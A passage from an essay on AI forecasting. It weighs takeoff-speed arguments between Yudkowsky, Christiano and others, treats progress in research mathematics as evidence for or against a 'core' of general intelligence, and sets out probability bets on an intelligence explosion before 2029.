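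It is less fair to Byrnes, who said clearly what he thinks language models will never do and expected to find out fairly soon. But he also places the core further away than Yudkowsky did in 2021, and that change should somewhat reduce confidence in the theory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a believer in the core gave language models a 20 per cent chance of proving major theorems without it, and a gradualist gave them 60 per cent. Their success should lower an undecided reader's confidence in the core from 50 to 25 per cent. Saying afterwards that the core lies elsewhere makes the theory fit the evidence again, but does not restore that confidence.

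Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a discussion in which Yudkowsky made the matching charge. Matthew Barnett had shown that the GPT models mostly continued an existing trend in how well programs predict text. Gwern replied that nobody could have told from the trend which scores would bring useful abilities. Yudkowsky called the gradualists' reasoning a "shell game". He said that after the abilities people care about jump, gradualists find a smooth underlying trend and tell everyone to expect abilities to improve smoothly next time. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict jobs, income or any benchmark, and that Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he disliked those.

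In March 2025, Todd published figures for what a "continuation of trend" would bring by the end of 2026. When he checked them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he found that progress had been faster. This counts against simply extending the old trends, but it does not refute the claim that mediocre systems come before great ones, because that claim allows the trend to steepen.

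That claim can be wrong only if it includes a length of time. Almost any change looks continuous if measured often enough. AlphaGo Zero's rating, for example, rose smoothly over a few days. Christiano gave a length in 2021, when he expected the interval to last years, while Yudkowsky suggested a month or an hour for self-improvement. The interval in research mathematics was about a year or less, which counts against Christiano's original version in that field. A gradualist who now accepts an interval of any length has given up the part of the view that distinguished it from Yudkowsky's.

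Some forecasters have begun to argue by giving probabilities for events by specific dates instead. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. If it happens, the result will favour Kokotajlo's forecast by at least 2.5 to 1, and if it does not, it will favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1. Neither result will show whether there is a core of general intelligence, because steady automation of research could also produce an explosion. To find that out, people will have to look at what AI systems could do just before the explosion.
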